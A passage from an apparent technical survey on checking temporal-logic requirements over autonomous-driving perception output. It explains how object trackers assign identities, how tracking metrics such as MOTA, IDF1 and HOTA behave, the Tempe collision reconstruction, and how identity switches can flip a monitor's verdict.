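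Formula (1) still depends on the detector, since a false detection can violate it and a missed pedestrian cannot. The proof also assumes that renaming leaves every attribute unchanged, which may not hold if the tracker helps to compute the attributes. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving software, has two rules that illustrate the difference. Both require the time to collision to stay above a threshold. The calculation for pedestrians and cyclists assumes that they stop suddenly, so it doesn't need their speed. The calculation for other vehicles assumes that they keep their current velocity. The benchmark runs in simulation, where velocities are known, but a real perception system may estimate them by comparing positions along a track. A wrong match could then change the verdict even though the formula is frame-local.

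Conversely, some cross-frame formulas don't need a tracker either. For example,

□∀a. (ped(a) → □∀b. ((a = b ∧ ped(b)) → d(b) ≥ 2))

is equivalent to (1). If (1) holds, every later detection of a pedestrian is at a safe distance anyway. If the longer formula holds, taking b = a in the current frame gives (1). Without the second ped(b) the equivalence fails, because the formula then also covers a person whom the detector later relabels as a cyclist.

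### A counterexample for the other formulas

Two pedestrians, P and Q, appear in four frames. Recordings A and B contain the same detections, but in B the two identifiers swap at 2 seconds.

| Time | Distance of P | Distance of Q | IDs of P and Q in A | IDs of P and Q in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4 m | 8 m | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 s | 4 m | 8 m | 1, 2 | **2, 1** |
| 4 s | 4 m | 8 m | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
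| 6 s | 8 m | 8 m | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

In recording A, object 1 is at 4, 4, 4 and 8 metres. Formula (3) is false because object 1 is close at 0 seconds and has not moved away by 3 seconds. Formula (4) is false because object 1 stays close from 0 to 4 seconds. In recording B, object 1 is at 4, 8, 4 and 8 metres, and object 2 is at 8, 4, 8 and 8 metres. Each close detection is followed 2 seconds later by a distant one with the same identifier, so formulas (3) and (4) are true. Formula (1) is true in both recordings.

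Formula (2) also depends on identifiers. Suppose one pedestrian is 10 metres away in both frames of a recording, and a second appears 1 metre away in the second frame. The formula is true because it does not apply to the second pedestrian. If the two identifiers are swapped in the second frame, the pedestrian from the first frame seems to be 1 metre away, and the formula is false.

In an extreme renaming, every detection gets a unique identifier. Formula (4) is then true of any recording, because no identifier lasts long enough to violate it. Formula (3) is false if any pedestrian comes within 5 metres, because the identifier from that detection never appears farther away.

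### Two ways of referring back

Formulas (3) and (4) react in opposite ways because they refer back to the pedestrian differently. Let ψ(b) be a condition on b in the current frame, such as d(b) > 5. As in the previous section, a formula can apply it to the earlier object a with "there is", as ∃b. (a = b ∧ ψ(b)), or with "for every", as ∀b. (a = b → ψ(b)). The two differ only when a is missing from the frame, which makes the first false and the second true. The consequences depend on the temporal operator in front:

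| | "There is ... and" | "For every ... if" |
|---|---|---|
| Always | a must stay in view and satisfy ψ throughout | a must satisfy ψ whenever it is in view |
| Eventually | a must be in view and satisfy ψ at some point | a must satisfy ψ at some point or be out of view at some point |

Formula (3) uses "eventually" with "there is", so it is violated if a pedestrian disappears at 4 metres and does not return in time. With "for every", the disappearance would satisfy it. An engineer who wants evidence that the pedestrian got away needs "there is", but will also get an alarm whenever someone turns a corner at close range.

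In (4), "there is" comes after a "not", which reverses its effect. The negation of ∃b. (a = b ∧ d(b) < 5) is ∀b. (a = b → d(b) ≥ 5), which is true when a is absent, so losing the pedestrian ends the stay. The two formulas also differ when a recording stops early. If it ends one second after a pedestrian comes close, while the pedestrian is still close, (3) is false and (4) is true.

One requirement from Hekmatnejad and colleagues mixes the two patterns. In English, every new object must receive a class within a second and keep it until the object disappears. The formula uses "for every" for objects that already have a class, so they may disappear. It uses "always, there is" for objects that start without one, so they must receive a class and then stay in view until the recording ends, which contradicts the English wording.

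It is possible to separate the two concerns, because

∃b. (a = b ∧ ψ(b)) is equivalent to ∃b. (a = b) ∧ ∀b. (a = b → ψ(b)).

The first part on the right requires the object to be present, and the second requires it to behave properly if present. Checking them separately shows whether a violation comes from a missing object or a bad distance. Another STPL formula requires presence alone, so that a new object must also exist in the next two frames if these fall within a second. The KITTI frames violate this formula because identifier 4 appears in frame 0 but is missing from frame 1.

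Such a requirement can also allow objects to disappear for legitimate reasons. Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote a formula requiring that if a high-confidence object disappears when it is not near the image borders, another object must be hiding it. They used this formula to check the "largely occluded" labels in 21 annotated KITTI recordings and found inconsistencies in 17.

### De re and de dicto

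Philosophers have studied the same ambiguity in sentences about belief. W. V. Quine, in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), distinguishes two meanings of "Ralph believes that someone is a spy":

- ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)
- Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy)

The first formula means that Ralph believes a particular person is a spy. The second means only that he believes there are spies, as most people do. Quine calls these senses relational and notional, but the usual terms today are *de re* ("about the thing") and *de dicto* ("about what is said"). In the first formula, a quantifier outside the belief clause binds a variable inside it, which is called quantifying in.

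"Always" and "eventually" are modal operators over moments, so a quantifier can again stand outside or inside them. The formula ∃a. □near(a) is *de re* and means that one particular person is near in every frame. The formula □∃a. near(a) is *de dicto* and means that someone is near in every frame, though it may be a different person each time. Reading (1) is *de dicto* and (2) is *de re*. Readings (3) and (4) select a pedestrian anew in each frame and then quantify into the inner temporal operator. Frame-local formulas never quantify into a temporal operator, so they can be evaluated without tracking identity across frames.

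Descriptions have the same ambiguity. "The nearest pedestrian is always at least 2 metres away" can mean that in each frame, the pedestrian nearest in that frame is at least 2 metres away, which amounts to (1). It can also mean that the pedestrian who is nearest now will never come closer than 2 metres, and checking this requires tracking that person across frames.

Swapping the order of a quantifier and a temporal operator can change whether a formula is true. Hekmatnejad and colleagues remark that their formula for "eventually, two objects have the same class" gives the same result if "eventually" moves inside the two quantifiers. This holds for the KITTI frames, because frame 0 already has two pedestrians, but it does not hold in general. If frame 0 has one car and frame 1 has two, the original formula is true and the altered one is false, because the altered formula's quantifiers range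 only over the objects in frame 0.

If the set of objects is fixed and every object is present in every frame, the order of "always" and "for every" doesn't matter, and neither does the order of "eventually" and "there is". (1) and (2) then mean the same thing, provided that the objects' classes don't change. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) states traffic rules over a given set of objects in this way, but a perception system doesn't provide such a fixed set.

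Quine doubted that quantifying in makes sense. In his example, Ralph suspects a man in a brown hat of being a spy. Ralph also knows of a respectable grey-haired man, whom he once saw at the beach, and doesn't realise that both are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Whether Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy seems to depend on how Ortcutt is described. Quine calls such a context referentially opaque, meaning that replacing one name of a thing with another can change whether the sentence is true. Kaplan's *Quantifying In* opens with an extreme contrast between two occurrences of "nine". In "Nine is greater than five" the word names a number, while in "Canines are larger than felines" the same letters occur only by accident.

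A tracker can reproduce Quine's Ortcutt problem by giving one pedestrian the identifier 7 and later the identifier 12. "Object 7 is eventually more than 5 metres away" may be false while the same statement about object 12 is true. Evaluating the statement by identifier then gives no single answer about whether *the pedestrian* is eventually more than 5 metres away.

Quine's solution is to treat the relational sense as a relation between Ralph, the property of being a spy and the man himself, whatever one calls him. As a result, Ralph believes of Ortcutt both that he is a spy and that he is not, though Quine denies that this amounts to believing a contradiction. STPL's variables hold identifiers rather than the people themselves, so quantifying in has a precise meaning, but the result is about people only if the identifiers follow them correctly.

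Substitution can fail in STPL even when the tracker makes no mistakes. In the confidence formula from the previous section, a and b hold the same identifier, but replacing the snapshot a with the live b would change the verdict.

In *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes: Quine Revisited*, Crawford (2008) argues that readers often confuse the notional–relational distinction with Quine's distinction between two-place and three-place belief. Temporal formulas can cause a similar confusion. The position of the quantifier determines whether a requirement is about a particular object, but not what makes a later detection the same object.

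### Roles instead of object variables

Role-typed Signal Temporal Logic can express "every" without object variables. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* to create dangerous traffic situations for testing driving software. Every agent has a role. One attacker causes the danger, and one ego vehicle is under test. Bystanders are further agents that the generator may change, and "others" are agents that it leaves as they are.

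The logic uses a number called robustness to measure how well a scenario satisfies a formula. It is positive if the formula holds with some margin and negative if it fails. For a comparison μ > c, robustness is μ − c divided by a typical scale. "And" and "always" take the minimum, "or" and "eventually" take the maximum, and "not" reverses the sign. If a role contains several agents, a predicate applies to each one present at that step, and its robustness is the minimum over these agents. For example, one clause requires the attacker to stay more than 0.3 metres from all others. If there are two others, 2 metres and 0.8 metres away, the margins before scaling are 1.7 and 0.5, and the minimum is 0.5.

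This is reading (1), with "for every" inside the temporal operator. Absent agents don't count, as in the "for every ... if" pattern. Negation turns the minimum into a maximum, so "not every agent is far away" correctly becomes "some agent is close". However, Zeng and colleagues define μ < c as short for ¬(μ > c), so a clause such as "speed(others) < 10", taken literally, would require only one of the others to be slow.

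Because the minimum is part of the predicate, a formula cannot follow one member of a group through time. Suppose two other agents are 4 and 8 metres away at one step, and 8 and 4 metres away at the next. Each of them is more than 5 metres away at some point. But "eventually, the distance to others is more than 5" is false, because the minimum is 4 at both steps. In general,

max over time of (min over agents) ≤ min over agents of (max over time),

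and reading (3) needs the right-hand side.

Roles with a single agent don't have this limitation. For instance, a clause about a braking attacker requires the same vehicle to decelerate at more than 3.5 m/s² for a full second. The role assignment fixes which vehicle is the attacker for the whole scenario, and because the scenario is generated, no tracker is needed to identify that vehicle.

### What traffic-rule formalisations use

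Published traffic rules use several of these readings, sometimes within one set of rules. The clearance rules of Chang and colleagues are close to the original English sentence. At every moment, the distance to every pedestrian or cyclist on the road must exceed a threshold. The people on the road may change from one moment to the next. These rules and their rules against collisions both use reading (1).

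Another of their rules requires the vehicle to slow down if it is approaching a pedestrian or cyclist fast and will soon come too close. The rule is cross-frame because it uses both the current approach speed and a later distance to the same person. The printed formula introduces this person with "there is", but the required deceleration also refers to them, so the rule makes sense only with "for every".

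*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger et al., 2020) places the quantifier outside the formula. The formula for its safe-distance rule refers to one other vehicle, and the accompanying text applies the rule to every other vehicle within sensor range. If that vehicle has just cut in, the ego vehicle has 3 seconds to restore the distance. Like (1), the rule covers newcomers, but the cut-in exception requires the monitor to recognise the vehicle that cut in. In recordings of German motorways, about 63 percent of the vehicles complied.

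Other rules in the same set don't need this. One requires vehicles to move aside to form an emergency lane when traffic is congested, defined as at least three vehicles ahead in the same lane travelling at no more than 2.78 m/s. Counting vehicles in one frame requires telling them apart, but not recognising them later.

*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) also applies several rules to every other vehicle in turn. Under "right before left", the ego vehicle may enter the intersection only if it doesn't endanger the vehicle with priority. Among other things, this means that while the ego vehicle is in the area where their paths cross, the vehicle with priority must not arrive there within the next second. The stop sign rule refers only to the ego vehicle, so it doesn't involve the identities of other vehicles.

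| Rule | Source | Position of "every" | Follows another road user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance from pedestrians and cyclists | Chang and colleagues | inside "always" | no |
| Slowing down for a pedestrian or cyclist | Chang and colleagues | inside "always", outside the look-ahead | yes |
| Safe distance, with cut-in exception | Maierhofer and colleagues | outside the formula | yes |
| Emergency lane | Maierhofer and colleagues | inside the predicates | no |
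| Right before left | Maierhofer and colleagues | outside the formula | yes |
| Stop sign | Maierhofer and colleagues | none | no |

In some formalisations, the formula alone is not enough to determine whether identity matters. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) uses plain linear temporal logic, whose smallest parts are true-or-false propositions without object variables, and separates the logical form of a rule from the interpretation of its predicates. If a proposition concerns "the vehicle being overtaken", the program that computes its value has to identify that vehicle in each frame. The motorway rules raise a similar issue, because Maierhofer and colleagues evaluate the predicates before passing the results to the monitor. An engineer has to inspect the predicate evaluation as well as the formula to find out whether such a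 rule depends on tracking.

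## How trackers assign identities, and how often they fail

The verdict on a cross-frame formula is only as reliable as the identifiers it compares. Most leading trackers assign these identifiers through tracking by detection, in which the detector and the tracker are separate programs.

### Tracking by detection, step by step

SORT, a simple and widely used tracker of this kind, looks only at the positions and sizes of boxes. Sun, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Identity Continuity in Thermal Video through Scene-Level Consistency*, ran it on thermal video of pedestrians at ten frames per second. SORT repeats five steps for each new frame:

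1. **Predict.** A Kalman filter, which estimates position and velocity from noisy measurements, moves the box of each track to where it should be now if the velocity has stayed constant.
2. **Score.** For every pair of a track and a detection, SORT divides the area that the two boxes share by the area that they cover together. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU), and the cost of the pair is 1 − IoU.
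3. **Assign.** The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total cost. SORT then rejects pairs with too little overlap. Sun and colleagues set this limit at an IoU of 0.001, so almost any overlap was enough.
4. **Update and start.** A matched detection gets the identifier of its track and corrects the track's estimated position. An unmatched detection starts a new track with a new identifier.
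5. **Delete.** A track without a match survives on predictions alone for a set number of frames, here 40, or four seconds. After that SORT deletes it.

A low limit in step 5 means that a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van gets a new identifier, but if the limit is high, the predicted box may drift until a different person walks into it and is given the pedestrian's identifier.

A confidence threshold can also make a tracker miss someone. Sun and colleagues passed only detections with a confidence of at least 0.5 to SORT, but a half-hidden person often scores lower. ByteTrack, another common tracker, therefore matches the high-confidence detections first and then tries the weaker ones on the tracks still unmatched. In experiments reported in the survey *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (2026), this two-stage matching had the best overall scores on all three datasets.

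### Two tracks and two detections

Suppose two pedestrians are walking to the right, slightly faster than the tracker predicts. All boxes are 100 pixels wide and have the same height and vertical position. The predicted left edges are at pixel 200 for track 1 and pixel 255 for track 2. The new detections, A and B, have their left edges at 230 and 290. If the left edges of two such boxes are d pixels apart, with d at most 100, their IoU is (100 − d)/(100 + d). This gives the following costs:

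| | Detection A (230) | Detection B (290) |
|---|---|---|
| Track 1 (200) | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| Track 2 (255) | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Matching track 1 with A and track 2 with B gives a total cost of 0.46 + 0.52 = 0.98, while matching 1 with B and 2 with A gives 0.95 + 0.40 = 1.35. The Hungarian algorithm selects the assignment with the lower total, which is correct here. A program that took the lowest-cost pair in the table first would match track 2 with A, at 0.40. That would leave B for track 1, and the pedestrians would swap identifiers.

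The assignment with the lowest total cost can also be wrong. Suppose two pedestrians walk towards each other, disappear behind a van, and turn back while hidden. The tracker predicts that they have passed each other, with pedestrian 1 at 255 and pedestrian 2 at 200, but pedestrian 1 reappears at 205 and pedestrian 2 at 250. Each correct pair has a cost of 0.67 and each wrong pair only about 0.10, so the Hungarian algorithm swaps the identifiers. SORT makes this assignment final immediately, whereas multiple-hypothesis trackers keep several possible assignments.

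### Recognising objects by appearance

Many trackers also compare what the objects look like. A neural network turns the image inside each box into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and is trained to produce similar embeddings for two images of the same person. Trackers usually measure the difference between two embeddings by their cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. DeepSORT, the tracker in *PerceMon*, adds this comparison to SORT.

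Suppose the tracker averages the cosine distance and the box cost. If the cosine distance is 0.1 for the same person and 0.8 for different people, each correct pair behind the van now has a cost of about 0.38 and each wrong pair about 0.45, so the pedestrians keep their identifiers. If they wear the same uniform and the cosine distance between them is only 0.2, a wrong pair has a cost of about 0.15 and the tracker swaps their identifiers again.

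Embeddings also make re-identification possible after long gaps, when an old position is of little help. But when two people overlap, the image inside one person's box partly shows the other, which can degrade the stored embedding. *FC-Track* (Ju, Zhao and Namiki, 2026) therefore stops updating a track's embedding while another box covers 30 percent or more of the track's box.

Trackers can repair some broken tracks from position and timing, without embeddings. In the thermal videos, Sun and colleagues gave a new track the identifier of a lost one if it started within 7 frames and 60 pixels of where the lost one ended. A second program then went through the finished recording and joined fragments up to 60 frames apart if each was the other's best match. This second step brought most of the improvement in identity scores. A monitor that checks recordings can use such repairs, but one in a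 moving vehicle would get them too late.

### Trackers that carry a query

In query-based trackers, a neural network does the matching. Each track has a track query, a vector that the network passes from frame to frame. The network combines the query with the features of the new image and outputs the object's current box and an updated query. The box gets the identifier of the query that produced it, so the tracker doesn't need a separate assignment step to link boxes across frames.

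*Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking* (Inoue, Sato and colleagues, 2026) examines how track queries change shortly before an identity switch. It compares tracks that would switch within the next three frames with stable ones, using DanceTrack (mostly group dances) and SportsMOT (team sports), two datasets in which many people look alike.

| | DanceTrack | SportsMOT |
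|---|---|---|
| Mean change of the query per frame, stable tracks | 1.24 | 1.47 |
| Mean change of the query per frame, before a switch | 2.88 | 4.65 |
| Chance that the track about to switch has the larger change | 83.5% | 89.2% |

The last row compares one randomly chosen track of each kind. Before a switch, updates also pointed more strongly towards the queries of other tracks, as if they had mixed in a neighbour's features. The track that later took over the person was usually nearby. When it was already active, it was among the five tracks with the greatest box overlap in more than 98 percent of cases on both datasets.

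A monitor might treat a sudden change in a query as a warning that an identifier has become doubtful. Inoue and colleagues did not test this, and they note that a sudden movement or a change of pose can also alter a query. Because switches are rare, even a fairly good indicator would produce many false alarms. Inoue and colleagues instead subtract part of the update that points towards nearby tracks, which raised HOTA, a combined score defined below, by an average of only 0.38 points out of 100.

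Another recent tracker, *LiAM-SAM* (Francisco, D'Amico and colleagues, 2026), builds on SAM2, a model that outlines objects in video and keeps a memory of each one. The paper reports that such trackers fail mainly at three stages. At the start of a track, the detector may report one person twice. During close contact, part of one person's image can enter the memory of another. After a long absence, the memory may be too old for the tracker to recognise the person. Corrections for these failures reduced identity switches on the DanceTrack validation videos from 36,210 to 1,416. Much of the reduction came from a rule that uses the past motion of strongly overlapping tracks to decide whether they are two people or one person tracked twice. Adding this rule to the corrections for the first and third stages cut the count from 13,407 to 1,456.

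### A catalogue of errors

The diagrams below show two pedestrians, P and Q, over five frames. A number is the identifier in that frame, a dash is a missed detection, and a dot means nobody is in view.

| Error | P | Q | Empty road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 1 1 1 1 | 2 2 2 2 2 | · · · · · |
| Missed detection | – 1 1 1 1 | 2 2 2 2 2 | · · · · · |
| False track | 1 1 1 1 1 | 2 2 2 2 2 | · 3 3 3 · |
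| Identity switch | 1 1 4 4 4 | 2 2 2 2 2 | · · · · · |
| Identity swap | 1 1 2 2 2 | 2 2 1 1 1 | · · · · · |
| Fragmentation, old identifier returns | 1 1 – 1 1 | 2 2 2 2 2 | · · · · · |
| Fragmentation, new identifier | 1 1 – 4 4 | 2 2 2 2 2 | · · · · · |
| Two objects under one track | 1 1 · · · | · · · 1 1 | · · · · · |

These errors overlap. A swap consists of two switches, and fragmentation with a new identifier includes one switch. A false track can also lie on top of a real person, who then has two identifiers at once. In the KITTI frames, the track with identifier 3 covers two objects.

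One incident can produce several errors. In a driving video from Francisco and colleagues, car 2 passes behind two other cars. Without their corrections, the tracker gives it a new identifier, 22, when it reappears and later confuses it with track 0.

### MOTA, IDF1 and HOTA

All three common scores compare the tracker's output with human annotations, called the ground truth. The oldest, Multiple Object Tracking Accuracy (MOTA), adds up the errors:

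MOTA = 1 − (FN + FP + IDSW) / GT

FN is the number of missed detections, FP is the number of false detections, and IDSW is the number of identity switches. GT is the number of annotated objects in each frame, summed over all frames.

IDF1 measures how many detections have the right identifier over the whole recording. It first pairs each real object with at most one identifier, and each identifier with at most one object, so that as many detections as possible fit. Then

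IDF1 = 2 IDTP / (2 IDTP + IDFP + IDFN).

IDTP is the number of detections that fit this pairing, IDFP is the number that do not, and IDFN is the number of annotated boxes with no fitting detection.

Higher Order Tracking Accuracy (HOTA) gives detection and identity equal weight. As *Beyond the Image Plane* (2026) explains, it is the geometric mean of a detection score, DetA, and an association score, AssA, averaged over stricter and looser requirements for how well the boxes must overlap. At one such requirement,

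HOTA = √(DetA × AssA), with DetA = TP / (TP + FN + FP).

TP is the number of correct detections. AssA is the average of a fraction calculated for each correct detection. For a correct detection of person P with identifier 1, the fraction is the number of correct detections that share both P and 1, divided by the number of boxes that involve P, identifier 1 or both, counting each matched pair of boxes once.

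Suppose two pedestrians are in view for 100 frames and the detector finds both perfectly. One tracker swaps their identifiers after frame 50 and keeps them swapped. Another swaps them for a single frame in the middle.

| | Switches | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent swap | 2 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Swap for one frame | 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

For the permanent swap, MOTA is 1 − 2/200. Any one-to-one pairing of people with identifiers matches only half of the 200 detections, so IDF1 is 0.5. Each person shares 50 detections with each identifier, out of 150 that involve the person, the identifier or both, so AssA is 1/3 and HOTA is √(1/3). MOTA is higher for the permanent swap because it counts each switch but not how long the wrong identifier lasts.

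Published results show the same pattern. Francisco and colleagues compare trackers on the DanceTrack test videos that all use the detector YOLOX (scores are in percent):

| Tracker | MOTA | IDF1 | AssA | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC-SORT | 92.0 | 54.6 | 38.3 | 55.1 |
| MOTRv2 | 92.1 | 71.7 | 59.0 | 69.9 |
| LiAM-SAM | 92.2 | 83.3 | 70.6 | 76.5 |

The MOTA scores differ by at most 0.2 points, while IDF1 varies by almost 29 points. MOTA can even fall when identity tracking improves. In *Unsupervised LiDAR-Based Multi-UAV Detection and Tracking Under Extreme Sparsity* (2026), a drone-tracking method that weighs several possible assignments reduced the average number of identity switches from 4.4 to 1.6, but MOTA fell from 0.573 to 0.570.

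Counting identity switches is not a substitute for IDF1, because a tracker that loses people altogether has fewer chances to switch them. *DOA-SORT* (2026) reports that ByteTrack makes fewer switches than the paper's own tracker on the DanceTrack validation videos, yet scores almost 4 points lower on IDF1 and more than 9 points lower on AssA.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best recent scores on the dance and sports datasets come from trackers that use SAM2.

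| Dataset | Tracker | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DanceTrack, test | LiAM-SAM | 83.6 | 79.6 |
| DanceTrack, test | SAM2MOT | 83.9 | 75.8 |
| SportsMOT, test | LiAM-SAM | 86.4 | 81.8 |
| BDD100K (driving), validation | LiAM-SAM | 73.4 | not reported |

SAM2MOT's slightly higher IDF1 on DanceTrack depends on thresholds tuned offline for each video, and a live system could not tune them that way. *TAQ-MOTR* (2026), a query-based tracker from November, has an IDF1 of 76.6 on DanceTrack. Even at an IDF1 of 83.6, roughly one detection in six is missing, false or under the wrong identifier.

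LiAM-SAM is also slow. On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, it handles five frames per second with 4 objects in view and two frames per second with 30. Discarding part of its memory roughly doubles the speed but lowers its HOTA score by about two points. The thermal videos run at ten frames per second, which the faster version can match with 4 objects but not with 30. A live monitor in a busy scene would therefore need a faster tracker, which would probably assign identities less reliably.

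The remaining errors on DanceTrack are mostly in association. *ARC-SORT* (2026) compares its own tracker, which needs no training, with trained systems that lead it by 7 to 8 points of HOTA. It attributes their lead entirely to association accuracy (AssA), on which they score 59 to 60 and its tracker scores 48.2. In traffic scenes, identity errors persist even with perfect detection. *Mask What Matters* (2026) compares several embedding networks on BDD100K, using human-annotated boxes instead of a detector's output. The networks still produced between 9,018 and 10,550 identity switches each.

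The usual score for nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings with three-dimensional boxes, is AMOTA. *RESOLVE* (2026) defines it as the average of MOTA over a range of operating points, such as different confidence thresholds. In *Delving into Dynamic Scene Cue-Consistency for Robust 3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), the tracker DSC-Track reached an AMOTA of 70.3 percent on the test set, the highest in a comparison of trackers that all used the CenterPoint detector. It made 31.3 percent fewer identity switches than 3DMOTFormer, though its AMOTA was only 2.1 points higher.

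Like MOTA, AMOTA can rank a tracker above another that makes fewer identity switches. The query-based tracker in *SCATR* (2026) made 69.1 percent fewer switches on the nuScenes validation set than tracking-by-detection methods, but its AMOTA was slightly lower than that of the best of them because their detectors were better. An engineer who needs stable identifiers for a cross-frame formula could therefore choose the wrong tracker by relying on AMOTA.

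Scores from nuScenes may also overstate how well trackers work in bad weather or darkness. *Radar-Informed 3D Multi-Object Tracking under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reports that CenterPoint's mean average precision, a measure of detection quality, is 58 percent on nuScenes and 33 percent on TruckScenes, a dataset with rain, fog, snow and night driving. A tracker that uses CenterPoint's detections on TruckScenes therefore starts from much worse input.

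### How long a wrong identity lasts

Ju and colleagues measured how long identity switches last on the validation set of MOT17, a collection of pedestrian videos. They counted the consecutive frames from a switch until the tracker recovered the right identity or the track ended. A switch is "long" if it lasts more than 10 frames, which is at least a third of a second in these videos. The number of long switches and the total number of frames in the table are calculated from their figures.

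| Tracker | Switches | Mean (frames) | Median (frames) | Long switches | Total frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 201 | 33.0 | 11 | 50% (101) | 6,600 |
| BoT-SORT | 199 | 32.9 | 5 | 39% (77) | 6,500 |
| TrackTrack | 236 | 22.9 | 5 | 37% (87) | 5,400 |
| FC-Track | 308 | 18.3 | 3 | 30% (91) | 5,600 |

The mean durations of identity switches are far above the medians, so most switches are brief and a minority last very long. For ByteTrack the mean is more than a second.

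FC-Track adds a correction to TrackTrack. If one box covers at least 80 percent of another, it compares the next detection with the embeddings stored before the overlap, and reassigns the detection if the other track is a clearly better match. The mean, median and share of long switches are lower with the correction, so Ju and colleagues conclude that it makes identities more stable over time.

The totals are less encouraging, because FC-Track makes 72 more switches than TrackTrack and slightly more long ones, 91 compared with 87. The share of long switches falls because FC-Track adds many short ones. The total time under a wrong identity doesn't fall either. Under IDF1, which counts more strictly, FC-Track does gain 161 correctly identified detections, on top of about 42,000. On the MOT17 test videos, both trackers make 837 switches and their IDF1 scores are almost the same, 82.81 and 82.78.

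The counts depend on the method. Elsewhere in the same paper, FC-Track has 398 identity switches on the validation videos and the baseline has 400. Switch counts from different papers are even harder to compare.

### Surviving an occlusion is not enough

Many switches happen when one person passes in front of another. In *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection*, Krejčí, Kost and colleagues (2025) tested whether a tracker that copes well with hidden people avoids switches, using three MOT17 videos from static cameras. They counted a switch only if two different tracks each followed the same pedestrian for about ten frames or more, and they counted some partial changes as half a switch.

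FastTracker, which led the public MOT17 ranking, tracked by far the most hidden pedestrians in all three videos. It also made the most identity switches of the five trackers in two of them, with 69.5 in one and 19.5 in the other. In the video with 19.5 switches, its MOTA was 0.915 and its IDF1 was 0.690. Krejčí and colleagues conclude that handling occlusions is not the same as handling switches. Their own method, which lowers the expected chance of detecting a pedestrian who is probably hidden, tracked more hidden pedestrians than an earlier version of the idea but made more switches in two of the three videos.

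FastTracker matched 17,175 pedestrian boxes in the first video and the new method matched 7,320, so FastTracker had many more chances to switch identifiers. Per 1,000 matched boxes, FastTracker made 4 switches and the new method made 6. The counts therefore don't show that coping with occlusion causes switches, but they do show that a tracker can find a hidden person again and still give them the wrong identifier.

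### The Tempe collision

A system can also lose an object's history while the tracker is still following it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found this when it used data from Uber's driving system to reconstruct the collision of 18 March 2018 in Tempe. A woman was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, where there was no crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash.

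To predict where an object would go, the system used its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was generally to continue along that lane. An object of the class "other" had no goal, and the system treated it as static. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions. NTSB's timeline records the effect at each step:

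| Seconds before impact | Class | Tracking history in use? | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | first detection | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar, a laser scanner) | no, treated as a new object | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | no | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle, unchanged | yes | along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | no at each change | static, or along the left lane when the class stayed the same |
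| 2.6 | bicycle | no | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle, unchanged | yes | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | no | static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | no | in the car's lane |

The system therefore discarded the object's history whenever it changed the object's class. When the class stayed the same, the system used the history again, but apparently only back to the latest change, and it still assumed a goal along the lane. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

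The tracker had not lost her, but the path prediction behaved as if her track had broken each time the system reclassified her. Scores such as IDF1 would miss this fault if the tracker's output kept one identifier throughout, because they don't measure how other programs use a track.

The discarded history was one of several causes. When the system detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it was designed to delay braking for one second to guard against false alarms. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down for most of the last six seconds.

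After the crash, Uber changed the path prediction so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the object's class changes. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before that time. Because that version also contained other changes, it is unclear from the simulation how much of the improvement came from keeping the earlier positions.

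## How a tracking error changes the verdict on a formula

A pedestrian walks up to a stopped vehicle, stands within 5 metres of it for 3.0 seconds and then walks away in full view. At 10 frames a second, the perception system detects the pedestrian within that distance in 31 frames. Formula (4) forbids stays of more than 2 seconds, so it is false when the identifiers are correct.

Suppose the tracker makes one mistake and changes the pedestrian's identifier from 1 to 4 at 1.5 seconds. Object 1 is close from 0 to 1.4 seconds and object 4 from 1.5 to 3.0 seconds. Neither stays close for more than 2 seconds, so formula (4) is true. The monitor wrongly reports that the requirement holds, even though the detector missed nothing and every distance is right.

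The timing of the switch does not have to be very unlucky. If the stay lasts L seconds, the limit is T and frames are δ seconds apart, a switch at time s leaves two pieces lasting s − δ and L − s. Both are within the limit when

L − T ≤ s ≤ T + δ.

In the example, an identity switch hides the violation if it occurs at any frame from 1.0 to 2.1 seconds, which covers 12 of the 30 frames where a switch could occur. One switch can hide a stay of up to 2T + δ, or 4.1 seconds here, and n switches can hide a stay of up to (n + 1)T + nδ.

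The same mistake has the opposite effect on a requirement that a close pedestrian must still be in view in the next frame:

(5) □∀a. ((ped(a) ∧ d(a) < 5) → ○w ∃b. (a = b))

At 1.4 seconds object 1 is close, and in the next frame no detection has identifier 1, so formula (5) is false even though the pedestrian was in view throughout. This false alarm at least prompts someone to look at the recording. The wrong verdict on (4) is a silent pass, meaning the formula is true on the tracker's output but would be false on correct data.

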